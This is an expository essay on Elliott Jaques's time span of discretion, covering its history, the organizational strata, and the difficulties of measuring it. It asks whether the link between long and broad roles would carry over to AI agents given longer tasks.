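# Time span of discretion in organizations as evidence that horizon and scope grow together

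## What time span of discretion is, and the inference drawn from it

Time span of discretion measures how much responsibility a job carries, in calendar time. It is the target completion time of the job's longest task, during which the person doing the job relies on their own judgment. Elliott Jaques (1917–2003), a Canadian-born psychoanalyst and social scientist, devised the measure in the 1950s at the Glacier Metal Company, a British engineering firm. He held that time spans lengthen up a hierarchy as responsibility broadens. He and his colleagues later built on this idea to develop stratified systems theory, a theory of organizations in which work falls into discrete levels. If the link between long tasks and broad ones comes from something in long tasks, and not just from the way companies hand out jobs, it may also apply to AI systems as people give them longer tasks.

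### The pay problem at Glacier

Jaques first worked with Glacier in 1947 as a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which used psychoanalysis and group psychology to study organizations. According to Douglas Kirsner, whose history is based mainly on conversations with Jaques, a three-year government grant funded a study of the entire company from 1948. When the grant ended, the firm's Works Council, made up of senior managers and elected representatives of staff and unions, wanted to keep Jaques but not the Institute. He continued alone from 1952, seeing psychoanalytic patients in the mornings and working at Glacier in the afternoons.

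By then Jaques had also given up on group decisions. The managing director, Wilfred Brown, and his divisional managers had asked for help because they kept failing to agree, and the managers blamed Brown's authoritarian personality. Jaques came to think that the decision was Brown's regardless of his personality, because Brown would answer for it whatever the group thought. From then on Jaques studied accountability, meaning what the holder of a given position answers for and to whom.

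Jaques was trying to solve a practical problem with pay, and he opened his book *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956) with a chapter on why payment disputes recur. Glacier already used job evaluation, in which an analyst typically gives a job points for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions and converts the total into a wage. Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in a critical report from Berkeley also called *Measurement of Responsibility*, wrote that Glacier's schemes worked well enough in normal times but tended to fail in critical periods. Job evaluation in general also stopped working at about the level of foreman. Above that level nobody could specify a standard performance to score, so companies set a rate for the person instead of the job.

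According to strategy+business's *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, Jaques spent a year and a half asking employees, in confidence, what they and others would earn if the company were really fair. To his surprise, their answers agreed. He called this felt-fair pay, but he could not see what the agreed figures depended on until three shop stewards pointed out that higher jobs had longer pay periods, from an hourly rate on the factory floor to a yearly salary for executives. In *Elliott Jacques in the Glacier Project*, an interview published by the Global Organization Design Society, a group devoted to Jaques's ideas, a speaker credits a single steward in a pub. Both accounts trace the idea to the shop floor. A pay period is not the length of a task, however, and Jaques needed about two more years to turn the stewards' clue into a measure.

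### Role, discretion and time span

Time span belongs to a role, meaning a position in an organization, rather than to the person who holds it. A new holder takes over the same time span if the manager assigns the same tasks, although Laner and colleagues noticed that managers often adjust the tasks to what they think the holder can do. Jaques used a separate term, "time horizon", for how long an assignment a person can handle. Later writers do not always distinguish the two. *Time Span of Discretion* (Saffo, 2011) defines the term as the longest task an individual can successfully undertake, which describes a person and would need quite different evidence. The plain word "horizon" is more useful for a third quantity, which is how far ahead a task's intended result lies, whoever does the task.

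Discretion is the part of a job that rules and instructions leave to the holder's judgment. Laner and colleagues illustrate it with a foreman who sends a newly hired operator out to buy a special wrench. The foreman can specify the size, price range, make, shop and even the route. Each instruction removes a choice, provided someone can check afterwards whether the operator followed it. If the foreman cannot say in advance which tool will do, instructions will not help, and someone with more experience has to go.

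Time span of discretion is "the target completion time of the longest task, project or program" in a role, in Jaques's wording as reported by Ross in *The Long View of Leadership*. Discretion can't be counted directly, but Jaques noticed that managers and subordinates both think of it as an absence of checking. If it takes three months for the result of a buyer's work to show whether the buyer judged well, the buyer has been working on their own judgment for three months, and that period can serve as an index of the discretion in the role. Laner and colleagues treated the proportionality between time span and discretion as a working hypothesis, and the definition doesn't guarantee it. The Global Organization Design Society likewise warns that time span is a length of time, not a type or amount of discretion.

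In Ross's examples, a machine operator may need a day to set up a lathe, a sales manager two years to rebuild a marketing organization, and a chief executive five years to turn a company around. Saffo gives a single shift for the line worker, six months or more for managers and several years for the chief executive. The gap between six months and two years for managers shows that a job title does not fix a time span, so someone has to look at the actual tasks to determine it.

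### Four kinds of breadth

The operator, the manager and the chief executive differ in more than time. Calling the chief executive's job "broader" is imprecise because the word covers at least four things, which do not always vary together.

The most obvious measure of scope is the number of people someone manages. In Jaques's scheme, as described in strategy+business, the head of a 5,000-employee organization works to a horizon of five to ten years, and the head of a 20,000-employee company to one of ten to twenty. But the scheme gives highly skilled professionals who manage just a few people the same horizon as department heads, one to two years. So even on Jaques's account, someone can have a fairly long horizon without many subordinates.

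The resources an employee commits are distinct from time span, but Jaques tied them to discretion from the start. *The Day of Judgement*, a BIOSS essay on his thought, quotes him from 1956 as saying that to give someone a job means "handing over to him or her a part of the resources" of the organization, which good judgment preserves or increases and bad judgment loses. He suggested a formula in which pay is a fixed percentage of the resources under an employee's discretionary control, equal to the interest rate at which the employer can borrow. At 5 percent, a salary of $10,000 would correspond to $200,000 of resources. Laner and colleagues did not vouch for the formula, but Crossman used the underlying idea to define a second measure, the span of resource deployment. This is the total dollar value of everything a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking whether its use has gone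 off course, including the subordinate's own time, the time of everyone below, equipment, buildings and supplies.

This second measure can make horizon and breadth appear to grow together when only the horizon has grown. Someone who uses $1,000 of resources a day commits $10,000 in ten days without a check and $100,000 in a hundred, even though the job is no broader. A fair comparison would use resources per day or the number of different resources the role draws on.

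The kinds of knowledge a role needs raise a similar problem. As Laner and colleagues read him, Jaques believed that time span already accounts for the skill, qualifications and experience a job demands. That may be true, but to show it, a researcher has to count the kinds of knowledge separately. Otherwise the link between time span and knowledge is only an assumption built into the measure.

The last kind, outside parties dealt with, fits the pattern worst. The lowest of Jaques's levels, with tasks of up to three months, includes salesclerks and ordinary police officers, who deal with the public all day. The service manager of a car dealership, another of Laner and colleagues' examples, agrees on a completion time with every repair customer. Even the junior operator sent out for a wrench deals with a shop. The variety of outside parties, or how much depends on each, may grow with the horizon,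 but the number of contacts probably does not.

### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

The length of a task can mean at least three different things. In an example from strategy+business, a purchasing manager might need up to three months to finalize a contract. This is the target completion time, which Jaques's measure records. Suppose the reading, drafting and negotiating would take a skilled person forty hours, which is the human working time. Suppose also that an AI system could do its share of that work in twenty minutes, which is the run time. Faster drafting would do little to shorten the three months, because most of that time goes on waiting for the supplier to reply.

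The plant manager whom Laner and colleagues discuss shows how much the first two lengths can differ. Jaques had found tasks of two, three and five years in the role, all concerning planning, new equipment and extensions to the plant. This work came up only occasionally and took little of the manager's time. Both the manager and the manager's superior saw running the plant as the main job, and in that work the Berkeley team found no task longer than about a year and a half. The five-year time span is correct by the definition, but it does not describe five years of steady effort or how the manager spends a typical week.

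AI researchers usually give task length in human working time. The standard measure comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "time horizon" as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures how much human labor an AI can replace (METR, 2026). It is often misread as how long an AI can work independently, a reading that METR also rejects on the question-and-answer page of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people whose times set the scale generally get the same instructions as the AI agents and work as fast as they can, so the figure doesn't include delays such as weeks of waiting for a supplier.

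*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses "horizon" differently again, for the length of the sequence an agent must sustain to reach its goal, measured in actions, tokens (the small units of text a model processes) or elapsed time, which is close to run time. The paper treats autonomy, the share of decisions an agent takes without a person, as a separate axis. Jaques's measure combines the two, because it counts only the time over which the role holder's own judgment governs the work. A forty-hour AI task therefore differs from a role with a forty-hour time span, and no fixed rate converts one into the other, because the share of time spent waiting varies from task to task.

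### The inference, step by step

World engagement, in what follows, means an agent's dealings with people, systems and resources outside its own workspace. The inference from Jaques's hierarchies to AI then runs like this:

1. In human work, longer horizons come with greater breadth.
2. The cause lies in long tasks themselves, and not in how organizations happen to divide work, pay people or promote them.
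3. AI agents given long tasks face the same cause.
4. So AI agents given longer tasks will need wider world engagement.

Jaques's claims are about employees. Saffo, who wanted to revive the idea in 2011, applied it to companies and to the kind of politician a country needs for a problem like climate change. Steps 3 and 4 are an inference being tested here, and neither writer drew it. A similar pairing appears in writing about AI. Benjamin Todd describes real jobs as ill-defined, long-horizon work, and lists coordination with team members alongside projects that span days or weeks. His example is getting a shelf installed, which involves choosing a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result. But this is a small job, and it would involve other people even if it took only an afternoon, because the householder does not put the shelf up alone.

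In the first two steps, it matters whether longer tasks usually come with breadth or require it. The first claim describes how jobs are distributed, and it could be true simply because companies give their senior people both the long projects and the large departments. The second means that the task would fail without the breadth. One clear exception would disprove the second claim, at least for the kind of breadth in question, while the first allows for a few. Strategy+business reports that Jaques placed Einstein and Mozart above every corporate level, and neither needed a workforce. They are imperfect exceptions, though, because no manager set them a task with a deadline, so there is no time span to measure. If long tasks only tend to come with breadth, an engineer should be able to give an agent a month-long task inside a sealed workspace. If they require it, the agent will need accounts,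 money or people to talk to before it can finish.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Step 1 needs measurements of time span across many roles, along with a separate measure of the people, resources, knowledge or outside parties each role involves. Figures on rank and pay bear on it only indirectly, because a high rank combines all these things. Laner and colleagues hint at this difficulty when they write that time span rises with organizational level, "as presumably does level of work".

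Establishing step 2 requires cases in which length and breadth vary separately, such as specialists with long projects and no staff, or departments that divide similar work differently, rather than more correlations of that sort. Detailed accounts of what people do on long tasks, from interviews or observation, can help show what the breadth is for. They might also show that breadth makes tasks longer, as when a task has to wait for a supplier's reply.

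Step 3 depends on why managers of long tasks need other people. If they need subordinates because one person has only so many working hours, an AI system that can run many copies of itself may not need them. If they need outside parties because somebody else owns the land, holds the permit or has to sign the contract, the AI system needs them too. Step 4 can be checked more directly, by seeing whether longer AI tasks involve more people, systems and resources outside the workspace. That test would bear on Jaques's pattern only if task length were measured by target completion time, whereas AI researchers usually record human working time.

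## Explanations of why longer roles are broader

Whether longer tasks are also broader depends on the mechanism that links length to breadth. Jaques proposed one mechanism, in the human mind. Three more can be developed from the writings of his colleagues and of the army researchers who took up his ideas.

### The strata

Jaques designed his explanation to fit a hierarchy of distinct levels, or strata, each with a minimum and a maximum time span. Lee (2017) describes eight of them in *The Practice of Managerial Leadership*. Nancy Lee worked with Jaques as a consultant, and he edited the chapters that explain the theory.

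| Stratum | Time span | Typical role | Way of handling information |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Operator, clerk | Declarative |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager, analyst | Cumulative |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Department manager | Serial |
| IV | 2 to 5 years | Manager of a function, such as sales | Parallel |
| V | 5 to 10 years | President of a business unit | Declarative, at a higher order |
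| VI | 10 to 20 years | Corporate executive vice president | Cumulative, at a higher order |
| VII | 20 to 50 years | Chief executive of a large corporation | Serial, at a higher order |
| VIII | 50 to 100 years | Head of a group of large corporations | Parallel, at a higher order |

Jaques took the boundaries from what employees told him about their managers. According to Lee, people whose roles had time spans under three months passed over any shift supervisor in between and named the first person above them with a time span over three months as their "real" manager. The same thing happened at one year, two years and each later boundary, even though the employees didn't know anyone's time span. Craddock and Koplowitz (2005) add in *FAQs* that employees went to these managers when they were stuck. So the boundaries originally marked a change in who could help, and Jaques still had to explain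 why that change should come at particular lengths of time.

### Four ways of handling information

Jaques had found breaks between levels of organization, and he supposed that there must be matching breaks in how people think. He and his wife, Kathryn Cason, distinguished four ways of handling information, which an observer can hear when someone is absorbed in an argument.

In declarative processing, a person offers separate, unconnected reasons. The equivalent at work is trying one remedy at a time. In Lee's example, a photocopier operator whose copies come out too pale changes the toner cartridge, as the manager has instructed, and goes back to the manager if that doesn't help. In cumulative processing, a person combines facts that prove little on their own, as when a detective puts three clues together and concludes that the thief works inside the company.

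In serial processing, each step makes the next one possible, so A leads to B, B to C, and C to the result. Lee describes a manager reorganizing a factory's machine department who considers training the operators section by section or all at once, then chooses one course and keeps the other in reserve. In parallel processing, a person runs several such chains at once and adjusts them to one another. A general sales manager does this when balancing the work and resources of several regional managers as conditions change. Ivanov, in *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, reduces the four types of processing to the logical forms "or", "and", "if-then", and several if-then chains at once.

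The same four ways recur with more abstract material. Jaques called each set of four an order of complexity. The lowest orders belong to childhood, and infants deal only with things someone can point to. Strata I to IV make up the order that Lee calls symbolic verbal, and Strata V to VIII make up the abstract conceptual order. The president of a business unit therefore uses direct judgment again, like the photocopier operator, but has to judge raw material shortages, strikes and rising costs, all of which affect one another. An executive vice president accumulates evidence, as the detective does, but about political and economic conditions around the world.

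On this account, longer roles are broader because a person who can run several chains of action at once keeps more activities going and also sees further ahead in each chain. Ivanov states that the levels of human capability created the levels of organization.

The mechanism has two weaknesses even before anyone tests it. First, Lee writes that a marketing director's role with a time span of three years differs substantially in complexity from one with a time span of four and a half. Both roles are in Stratum IV, so both directors would use parallel processing, and the way they handle information can't explain the difference. Second, Lee concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure the complexity of a task. The textbook chapter *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* attributes it to the number, variety, rate of change and interweaving of the variables involved. None of these is a length of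 time, so a researcher would have to measure them separately from time span, as with the kinds of knowledge a role needs.

### How staff grows with time span

Jaques did supply numbers for breadth in people. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) reproduces a table in which he sets a maximum number of employees for each time-span boundary. The right-hand column below is calculated for comparison.

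| Boundary | Maximum staff in Jaques's table | Staff if each higher manager has seven direct subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 50 (starting point) |
| 2 years | 350 | 357 |
| 5 years | 2,500 | 2,506 |
| 10 years | 20,000 | 17,549 |
| 20 years | 150,000 | 122,850 |

Staff grows seven- or eightfold from one boundary to the next, while time span roughly doubles. Over the whole range, staff grows 3,000-fold and time span twentyfold. If staff grows as time span raised to some power *k*, then *k* = ln 3,000 / ln 20, or about 2.7. The power is lowest between two and five years, at about 2.1, and highest between five and ten years, at 3.

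The dollars in Crossman's measure of resources add up as days pass, but a headcount does not. If these figures described real companies, the longer roles would be broader in headcount by any fair comparison.

But these numbers are the theory's norms for a well-designed organization, not counts of actual staff. Other versions of the theory give different numbers. Xray Delta's *The Continuing Importance of Elliot Jaques’ Requisite Organization Work*, a practitioner's blog post, has a ceiling of 6,000 people for Stratum V, where Jaques's table has 20,000. Its figures for Strata II to V give a power of about 1.9. Real hierarchies have often looked quite different. Lee says that many large companies had 12 or even 15 layers not long ago, while the theory's limit for a large corporation is seven.

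Long tasks are also not needed to explain the pattern in the norms. Suppose that a first-line manager has fifty workers and that every higher manager has seven managers directly under them. A Stratum III manager then has 350 workers and seven managers, or 357 people. A Stratum IV manager has seven groups of that size, each with its own head, or 2,506 people. This calculation comes close to Jaques's table at every level without using any length of time. The power of 2.7 appears only when someone labels the levels with times that roughly double from one level to the next. The power would be about 2.1 with five subordinates per manager and about 3.1 with ten.

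Worth and Brooks report Jaques's own view that the time spans apply in peacetime and that war compresses them. A brigade commander whose longest task shrinks from three years to three months still commands the whole brigade. The fixed number of subordinates per manager therefore explains why higher managers have more people under them, but not why their tasks also take longer.

### One mental capacity for both

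According to Lee, a person's capacity for handling information includes, among other things, how many factors they can deal with, how fast those factors can change, and how far ahead they can anticipate them. Lee regards this capacity as innate, like height, and as maturing along a predictable path. If one capacity covers all of these, people who can plan ten years ahead will also be able to keep many factors in view, whether or not they manage anyone.

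One of Jaques's own examples, which Worth and Brooks quote, shows what this would look like. A company asked a designer for a large machine that would do the work of an existing one on different principles. The designer had to represent the existing machine as force fields, stresses and degrees of freedom, stop thinking about the machine, and work on the abstractions until they yielded something the company could build. Jaques placed this work in Stratum IV, where tasks take two to five years. The work involves a great many variables, but nothing in the example requires a staff.

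Ivanov defines capability by how far into the future someone can plan goals, so the part of the explanation that says capable people have long horizons is true by definition. Tests of individual capability would still have to show that these people can also handle more factors at once.

The larger problem with the shared-capacity explanation is that it is about people, whereas the inference from Jaques's hierarchies is about tasks. If an employee can plan far ahead and handle many things at once, a company would sensibly create a long, broad role to use both abilities. But it could also give that person a long, narrow task. A shared capacity would therefore explain why companies combine length with breadth, but it would not show that the long task needs the breadth. An AI system also need not have the same combination of abilities.

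### Tasks inside other tasks

A simpler explanation, which requires no theory of the mind, starts from how managers divide work. In one of Lee's examples, a researcher named Hank has three months to write a report. Hank's manager will combine it with material from Sue and Jose and use the result to advise the company's president. The manager's task can't end before Hank's does, and it includes the work of three other people. If the president's task contains the manager's, it ends later and includes more people's work. Horizon and breadth therefore grow together at every level.

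In *Aligning Multiple Time Horizons and Multiple Functions in Strategic Planning and Budgeting*, Jaques, Bygrave and Lee (2001) recommended that companies make plans of 1, 3, 7, 12 and 25 years, each tied to a layer of the organization. The longer plans include the shorter ones, so a chief executive's 25-year plan has milestones at 12, 7, 3 and 1 years.

The US Army seems to have arrived at something similar without the recommendation. *Military Applications of Stratified Systems Theory*, by T. O. Jacobs, describes four-star generals setting a strategic direction, within which three-star generals develop programs of about 12 years and two-star generals carry out plans of six to eight years. *Senior Leadership Performance Requirements at the Executive Level*, by Jaques, Clement and colleagues, also describes three-star generals creating a concept of 12 to 15 years for the commands below them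 to work within.

Containment guarantees that a manager's horizon is longer than the subordinates', but not that it doubles between strata. If Hank, Sue and Jose work at the same time for three months each, their manager needs three months plus perhaps two weeks to combine the results. If they have to work one after another, the manager needs nine months or more. Jaques's norms, with staff growing about sevenfold and time about twofold, would require most of the work to run in parallel, with a few stages in sequence.

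The proportion of work that must be done in sequence presumably depends on the industry. A builder can't put the roof on before the walls are up, while a retail chain can refit a hundred shops in the same month. If containment is the main cause, time spans should rise more steeply up the hierarchy at the builder than at the retailer, whereas Jaques's theory has the same time-span boundaries between levels for both.

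### More time for outside events

A buyer with three months to finalize a contract can usually assume that the law, the competition and the supplier's ownership will stay the same, but nobody can assume that for ten years. The longer a task runs, the more outside events can disrupt it, and the more the person responsible has to know about the world outside the organization or deal with people there.

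The chance that a task will escape outside disruption falls quickly as the task gets longer. Suppose that outside changes serious enough to upset a plan occur independently, once a year on average. A three-month task then has a 78 percent chance of avoiding them, a two-year task 14 percent, and a ten-year task about 1 in 22,000. But the expected number of changes rises only in proportion to time, so exposure to them can't alone explain why staffs grow as the 2.7th power of a role's time span. It better explains why longer roles involve more outside parties and more kinds of knowledge.

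Harris and Lucas (1994), in *Executive Leadership*, a study for the army, draw a similar explanation from earlier organization theorists. A decision becomes more complex with the number of factors that intervene between cause and effect, the uncertainty about those factors, the speed at which they change, and the delay before the effect appears. They report that all four are greater at the executive level, where people must look outside the organization, while people at lower levels look inside it.

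In one cited case, Tichy's 1983 model of strategic change assumed a five-year planning horizon and concentrated on factors inside the firm. But when Tichy and Devanna then studied chief executives of large multinational companies, they found longer horizons and a focus on factors outside the firm. That fits the explanation, but the executives all held top positions, so either the horizon or the position could have turned their attention outward.

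Someone has to deal with outside events, but it need not be the person with the long task. Jacobs reports that three-star generals in the office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff screened out "environmental noise" so that the six-to-eight-year plans below them could stay stable. The officers carrying out those plans had long tasks and some protection from outside events. In that arrangement, the organization as a whole needs breadth and can decide which roles should have it.

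### Long deadlines for large budgets

The explanation least favorable to the theory is that organizations assign long deadlines along with large budgets. On this account, a senior manager gets a multiyear budget, a large department and outside contacts because they come with the rank. The planning calendar then sets the length of the longest task in the role, regardless of how much time the work needs.

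Jacobs provides some support for the budget explanation. The six-to-eight-year time span of two-star generals came from the Defense Department's cycle for planning, programming and budgeting, which their responsibilities largely followed. Jaques saw the same period as the longest over which work can be planned in concrete detail, because political, economic and technical uncertainties remain unresolved beyond it. The six to eight years therefore fit both the budget explanation and the one based on outside events.

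Jaques, Bygrave and Lee noted that nobody had established planning horizons in principle, and that in practice they ranged from one year to more than twenty. The horizons therefore appear to be set by convention. This could mislead later researchers, because a company that adopts the recommended horizons will then have time spans that match the strata, whether or not the theory is correct.

Some long horizons, however, come from the thing bought. Jacobs writes that a large purchase shuts out competing ones for years or even decades, which is one reason the top of a large organization has to look more than twenty years ahead. *A Different Interpretation of Elliott Jaques' Levels of Work*, a talk published by the Global Organization Design Society, gives the example of an aircraft carrier, which would tie up money for 40 to 45 years that the navy could have spent otherwise. But those decades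 are how long the decision has consequences, and time span counts only the task of acquiring the ship, which ends far sooner.

A longer deadline can also make a role broader. Lee insists that a report due in six months is a different task from the same report due in one. With six months, the writer can track down every relevant reference, whereas with one month the search has to be cursory. If budget calendars give senior people more time, they may draw on more kinds of knowledge because they have time to, even when the work doesn't require it.

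### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations are compatible. Containment best explains why longer roles involve more people, outside events why they involve more outside parties, a shared capacity why they involve more kinds of knowledge, and budgeting why they involve more resources. The explanations predict different results when one of the factors they rely on is missing or changes by itself.

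| Explanation | Specialist with no subordinates | Work in a closed setting | Change in the budget cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mental capacity | Longer time spans still go with more factors and kinds of knowledge | Same pattern, without outside parties | Little effect while the same people do the same work |
| Tasks inside other tasks | No link with people; long time spans are uncommon | Time span and number of people still rise together | Little effect unless subordinates' tasks change length |
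| More outside events | Longer tasks involve more outside parties and outside knowledge | The link largely disappears | Little effect if the work takes as long as before |
| Long deadlines for large budgets | Time spans are mostly short, because the budgets are small | The link remains wherever seniors hold the budgets | Time spans follow the cycle; people and resources stay the same |

Jaques's theory allows for specialists at senior levels. Lee writes that "individual contributors", who produce the final output themselves, can work at any level. His example is a bank's chief economist, who would typically report directly to the chief executive. If the chief executive's role is in Stratum VII, the theory puts the economist one level lower, with a time span of ten to twenty years. The economist may manage no one, even though managers in that stratum may have tens of thousands of people under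 them.

A measured time span of that length would count against containment and budgeting as general explanations. It would not show whether the explanation is a shared capacity or outside events, because an economist studies the outside world. The machine designer's case would be more useful here, because the design's many variables are mostly inside the machine.

Closed settings with long time spans are hard to find, because a task can last for years and still have a short time span. Two technicians in a laboratory might study how a metal ages over ten years, with no outside contact. If they follow a fixed procedure and a manager can check their readings every month, the time span is only a month. A proper test needs a closed setting in which nobody can tell for years whether the person in charge judged well.

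A change in the budget cycle comes closest to an experiment. Suppose the Defense Department cut its cycle from six or eight years to three. If deadlines follow budgets, the time spans of two-star generals should fall by about half, even though their divisions keep the same soldiers and equipment. If the work itself requires long tasks, those tasks should continue under another name, because replacing a fleet of tanks would take as long as before. A researcher would have to compare all of a general's tasks before and after the change. Time span counts only the longest task, so one surviving project could hide the fact that the others had become shorter.

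## How the time span of a role is measured

Because time span counts only the longest task in a role, measuring it requires finding that task and establishing when the manager wants it finished. Jaques published two procedures for this. In the first, from 1956, the analyst questioned both the manager and the job holder, reconciled their accounts, followed the work through at least two complete cycles of tasks and reported a range of times. In the second, from the handbook *The Use of Time-Span of Discretion to Measure the Level of Work* (Jaques, 1964), the analyst gets all the information from the manager and reports a single figure. Laner and colleagues, who compared the two, attribute the change to the time the first procedure took, since one cycle of tasks in a vice president's role can last five to seven years.

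### From a job to its longest task

The analyst begins by asking the manager what tasks the subordinate has. A task must have an objective, a start and a target completion time. For example, training a stated number of new operators in a year, to the standard that a particular department requires, counts as a task. Managers rarely describe work in those terms. Those whom Laner and colleagues interviewed offered phrases such as "to take care of maintenance" and "to sell our product". Adding that the subordinate reports on sales every three months doesn't define a task, because a progress report doesn't show what the subordinate has to achieve, or by when.

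The analyst then sets aside the parts of each task that instructions prescribe, such as a janitor's hourly rounds. A janitor who skips the rounds shows negligence rather than poor judgment, so the rounds themselves don't count toward the time span.

Some tasks start without an order from the manager. For example, a company's legal adviser has a general responsibility to represent it in court, and each case becomes a task when the brief arrives, not when the hearing opens. According to handbook passages in *TimeSpan*, a set of slides by Solaas, Kraines and Lindberg (2009), such tasks have implicit deadlines that follow from the manager's general limits on cost, time and quality. The analyst has to find these deadlines too. The handbook confines the search for the longest task to recurring work, development projects and the training of new subordinates.

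The next step in the measurement depends on who decides the order of the work. In a multiple-task role, the job holder has several tasks at once and chooses which to work on. The time span of such a role is that of its longest task, which need not be the hardest. In an example from Lee, a subordinate has five tasks due by the end of the day, two due next week and one due in two weeks, so the time span is two weeks. Lee uses the longest task because the subordinate can take time from it to finish the others, and the manager may not find out until the longest task is late.

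In a single-task role, the manager sets the order of tasks and the job holder finishes each one before starting the next. Most of these roles are in first-line work. The manager soon notices late work but may take some time to notice slightly careless work. The analyst therefore measures how long work just below the acceptable standard could continue before the manager noticed.

Time span also depends on how much the manager delegates. *Determining the complexity of a role*, a recorded training session on the time-span interview, uses the example of a four-year project with several phases. If the manager must approve each phase before the subordinate starts the next, the time span is the length of the longest phase. If the subordinate is responsible throughout, and the manager only checks that nothing has gone badly wrong, the time span is four years. The project can involve the same people,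 money and outside parties in both cases.

Looking far ahead doesn't lengthen a time span either. In the same session, the trainer explains that someone with two months to produce an 18-month forecast has a two-month task.

### The invoice clerk

Many managers say they have no deadline in mind. The analyst then suggests times that are plainly too long or too short and narrows the gap, a method called successive approximation. In a handbook passage that Worth and Brooks reproduce, a manager can't say when a subordinate should finish a design. The manager laughs at ten years and says a few hours would be impossible. The manager thinks the subordinate would need at least a month but that a year would be too long, and eventually settles on about six months.

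The same kind of questioning can establish how fast someone should work. Laner and colleagues take an example from Jaques in which a manager at an accounting firm can't say how many invoices a clerk should check in a day. There are about 700 a month, and some take seconds while others take an hour or more. When asked about specific numbers, the manager says that one a day would be slow, a thousand impossible, five very slow and fifty very good. The manager wouldn't want fewer than 30 and couldn't expect more than 35. This range fits the monthly total, since 700 invoices over 21 working days is about 33 a day.

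Suppose the clerk slips to 28 or 29 a day. After two working weeks, the clerk has checked about 285 invoices instead of the 300 to 350 the manager expected. The manager might notice the shortfall, but would probably wait another week or two to be sure something was wrong. The time span is therefore about four working weeks. By then the clerk is about 30 invoices behind, or about one day's work.

Four weeks is much longer than any single invoice takes. The manager needs that long to notice the lapse because it is small and the invoices vary so much. If a computer compared the clerk's output with the expected rate every evening, the manager would notice sooner and the time span would be shorter, even though the clerk's work would be the same.

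The trainer in *Determining the complexity of a role* recalls asking Jaques about the time span of an airline pilot whose flights last five hours at most. Jaques replied that it had been 18 months when he last measured it, because it took that long to see how well a pilot balanced punctuality against keeping passengers comfortable. For an air traffic controller it was six months, because it takes months to see a tendency to work slightly too slowly or too fast, though everyone would know at once if the controller directed two planes to the same place.

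In single-task roles, time span measures how slowly evidence of poor judgment accumulates, and in multiple-task roles it measures deadlines. Laner and colleagues suspected that the technique combined two or even three different scales. A clerk's four weeks and a manager's two years are therefore not quite comparable. But the change of scale doesn't explain why time spans rise up the hierarchy. If anything, it makes the rise look smaller, because the clerk's time span would be about an hour if it depended on the longest invoice.

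### What the Berkeley trials found

With support from the US Office of Naval Research, Laner and colleagues spent 18 months testing the technique in several industrial plants around San Francisco Bay. They confirmed Jaques's claim that it is measurement and not just rating. Once the manager has set the tasks and deadlines, the analyst only has to count days, weeks or months, which mean the same to everybody. The researchers knew of no other method that could place jobs on a single scale up to the top of an organization.

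Time-span measurement was only moderately precise. Jaques's rules allow an analyst to round time spans of five years or more to the nearest year, those of two to five years to the nearest half year, and those of one to four weeks to the nearest day. Laner and colleagues put the resulting error at around 20 percent in either direction. A role measured at 11 months might therefore belong above the one-year boundary, but errors of that size can't explain the range of time spans from months to decades.

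Equally competent analysts sometimes disagreed by more than this about the same position, especially in low-level jobs. Laner and colleagues knew no analyst who would defend even their own results for single-task roles with complete confidence. Agreement was much better for higher-level jobs. They thought this was partly because the rules allow wider margins there, and probably also because the work itself fits the idea of time span more closely.

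At higher levels, the main danger is missing a task altogether. For the plant manager discussed earlier, an interview could easily miss the occasional planning and expansion projects, which would lower the measured time span from five years to about a year and a half. That would move the role from the boundary between Strata IV and V down to Stratum III. In Jaques's staffing norms, the longer time span goes with up to 2,500 employees and the shorter one with at most 350, though the plant's actual workforce would be the same in both cases.

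The shorter procedure makes such omissions more likely, because the analyst no longer has to consult the subordinate. Laner and colleagues found that they always needed the subordinate's account, and that managers couldn't know all the tasks that arise from a general responsibility. The handbook also restricts the search to tasks that the manager "currently" assigns, but doesn't make clear how far back to look. An engineer who finished a four-year project last month might now have a time span of one year.

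Subordinates can overstate a role's time span. In a case from *Determining the complexity of a role*, a manager gave 18 months as the length of a subordinate's longest task, while the subordinate reported a three-year project. The manager knew about the project but didn't regard it as part of the job.

Similar difficulties appeared outside industry. Gould (1985), in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, applied the technique to 37 jobs in four libraries and found time spans from two weeks to 18 months. Most cases required several interviews with the manager, and Gould couldn't obtain a time span for four of the 17 professional librarians. Nine of the other 13 had time spans of exactly 18 months, which suggests that managers were choosing round numbers. When a time span fell on the boundary between two strata, Gould placed the job according to how abstract the work was, so the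 final levels did not depend on time alone.

### The interviewer's expectations

An interviewer's idea of how senior a role is can also affect the result. When an interview turns up no task "reasonably long" for the role's probable level, the trainer in *Determining the complexity of a role* asks about managerial work, such as whether the subordinate should always be working on what the team will be able to do in 18 months, two years or four years.

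Those tasks may be real, since managers often forget to mention them. But if interviewers search harder for long tasks in senior roles, they will tend to find longer time spans there. Senior people usually have more subordinates, so the extra searching would make measured time span rise with the number of subordinates even if the work didn't.

In the session's live demonstration, a manager's estimate of a task's time span changes during questioning. The manager wants an employee relations director to end the company's dependence on an outside personnel provider. The manager gives 18 months for the change, then considers two years for the whole process, and returns to 18 months after more questions. A participant points out a problem with having a second person interview the manager to check the answer: the first interview has already made explicit what the manager previously knew only implicitly.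 Another participant mentions research showing high agreement between interviewers, but gives no figures. Even high agreement could partly reflect the manager's memory of the first conversation.

Practitioners differ on how difficult the technique is. In the slides by Solaas and colleagues, the consultant Herb Koplowitz reports that people find it easy to learn. Lee finds it hard to use and to teach at lower levels, and combines rough time spans with managers' judgments about the relative level of roles. This may work well for a company that wants to reorganize, but the results are weaker evidence about time span, because managers may already be thinking of staff or budgets when they judge a role's level.

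The slides also quote Jaques's defense of the technique. He wrote that a butcher's scale is no less accurate because the butcher puts a thumb on it, and that a manager who is unclear about a subordinate's work can't expect an accurate result. This is a fair defense of the technique, but a researcher comparing hundreds of roles still has to use the measurements and has no easy way to tell which managers were unclear.

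### Why the longest task favors broad roles

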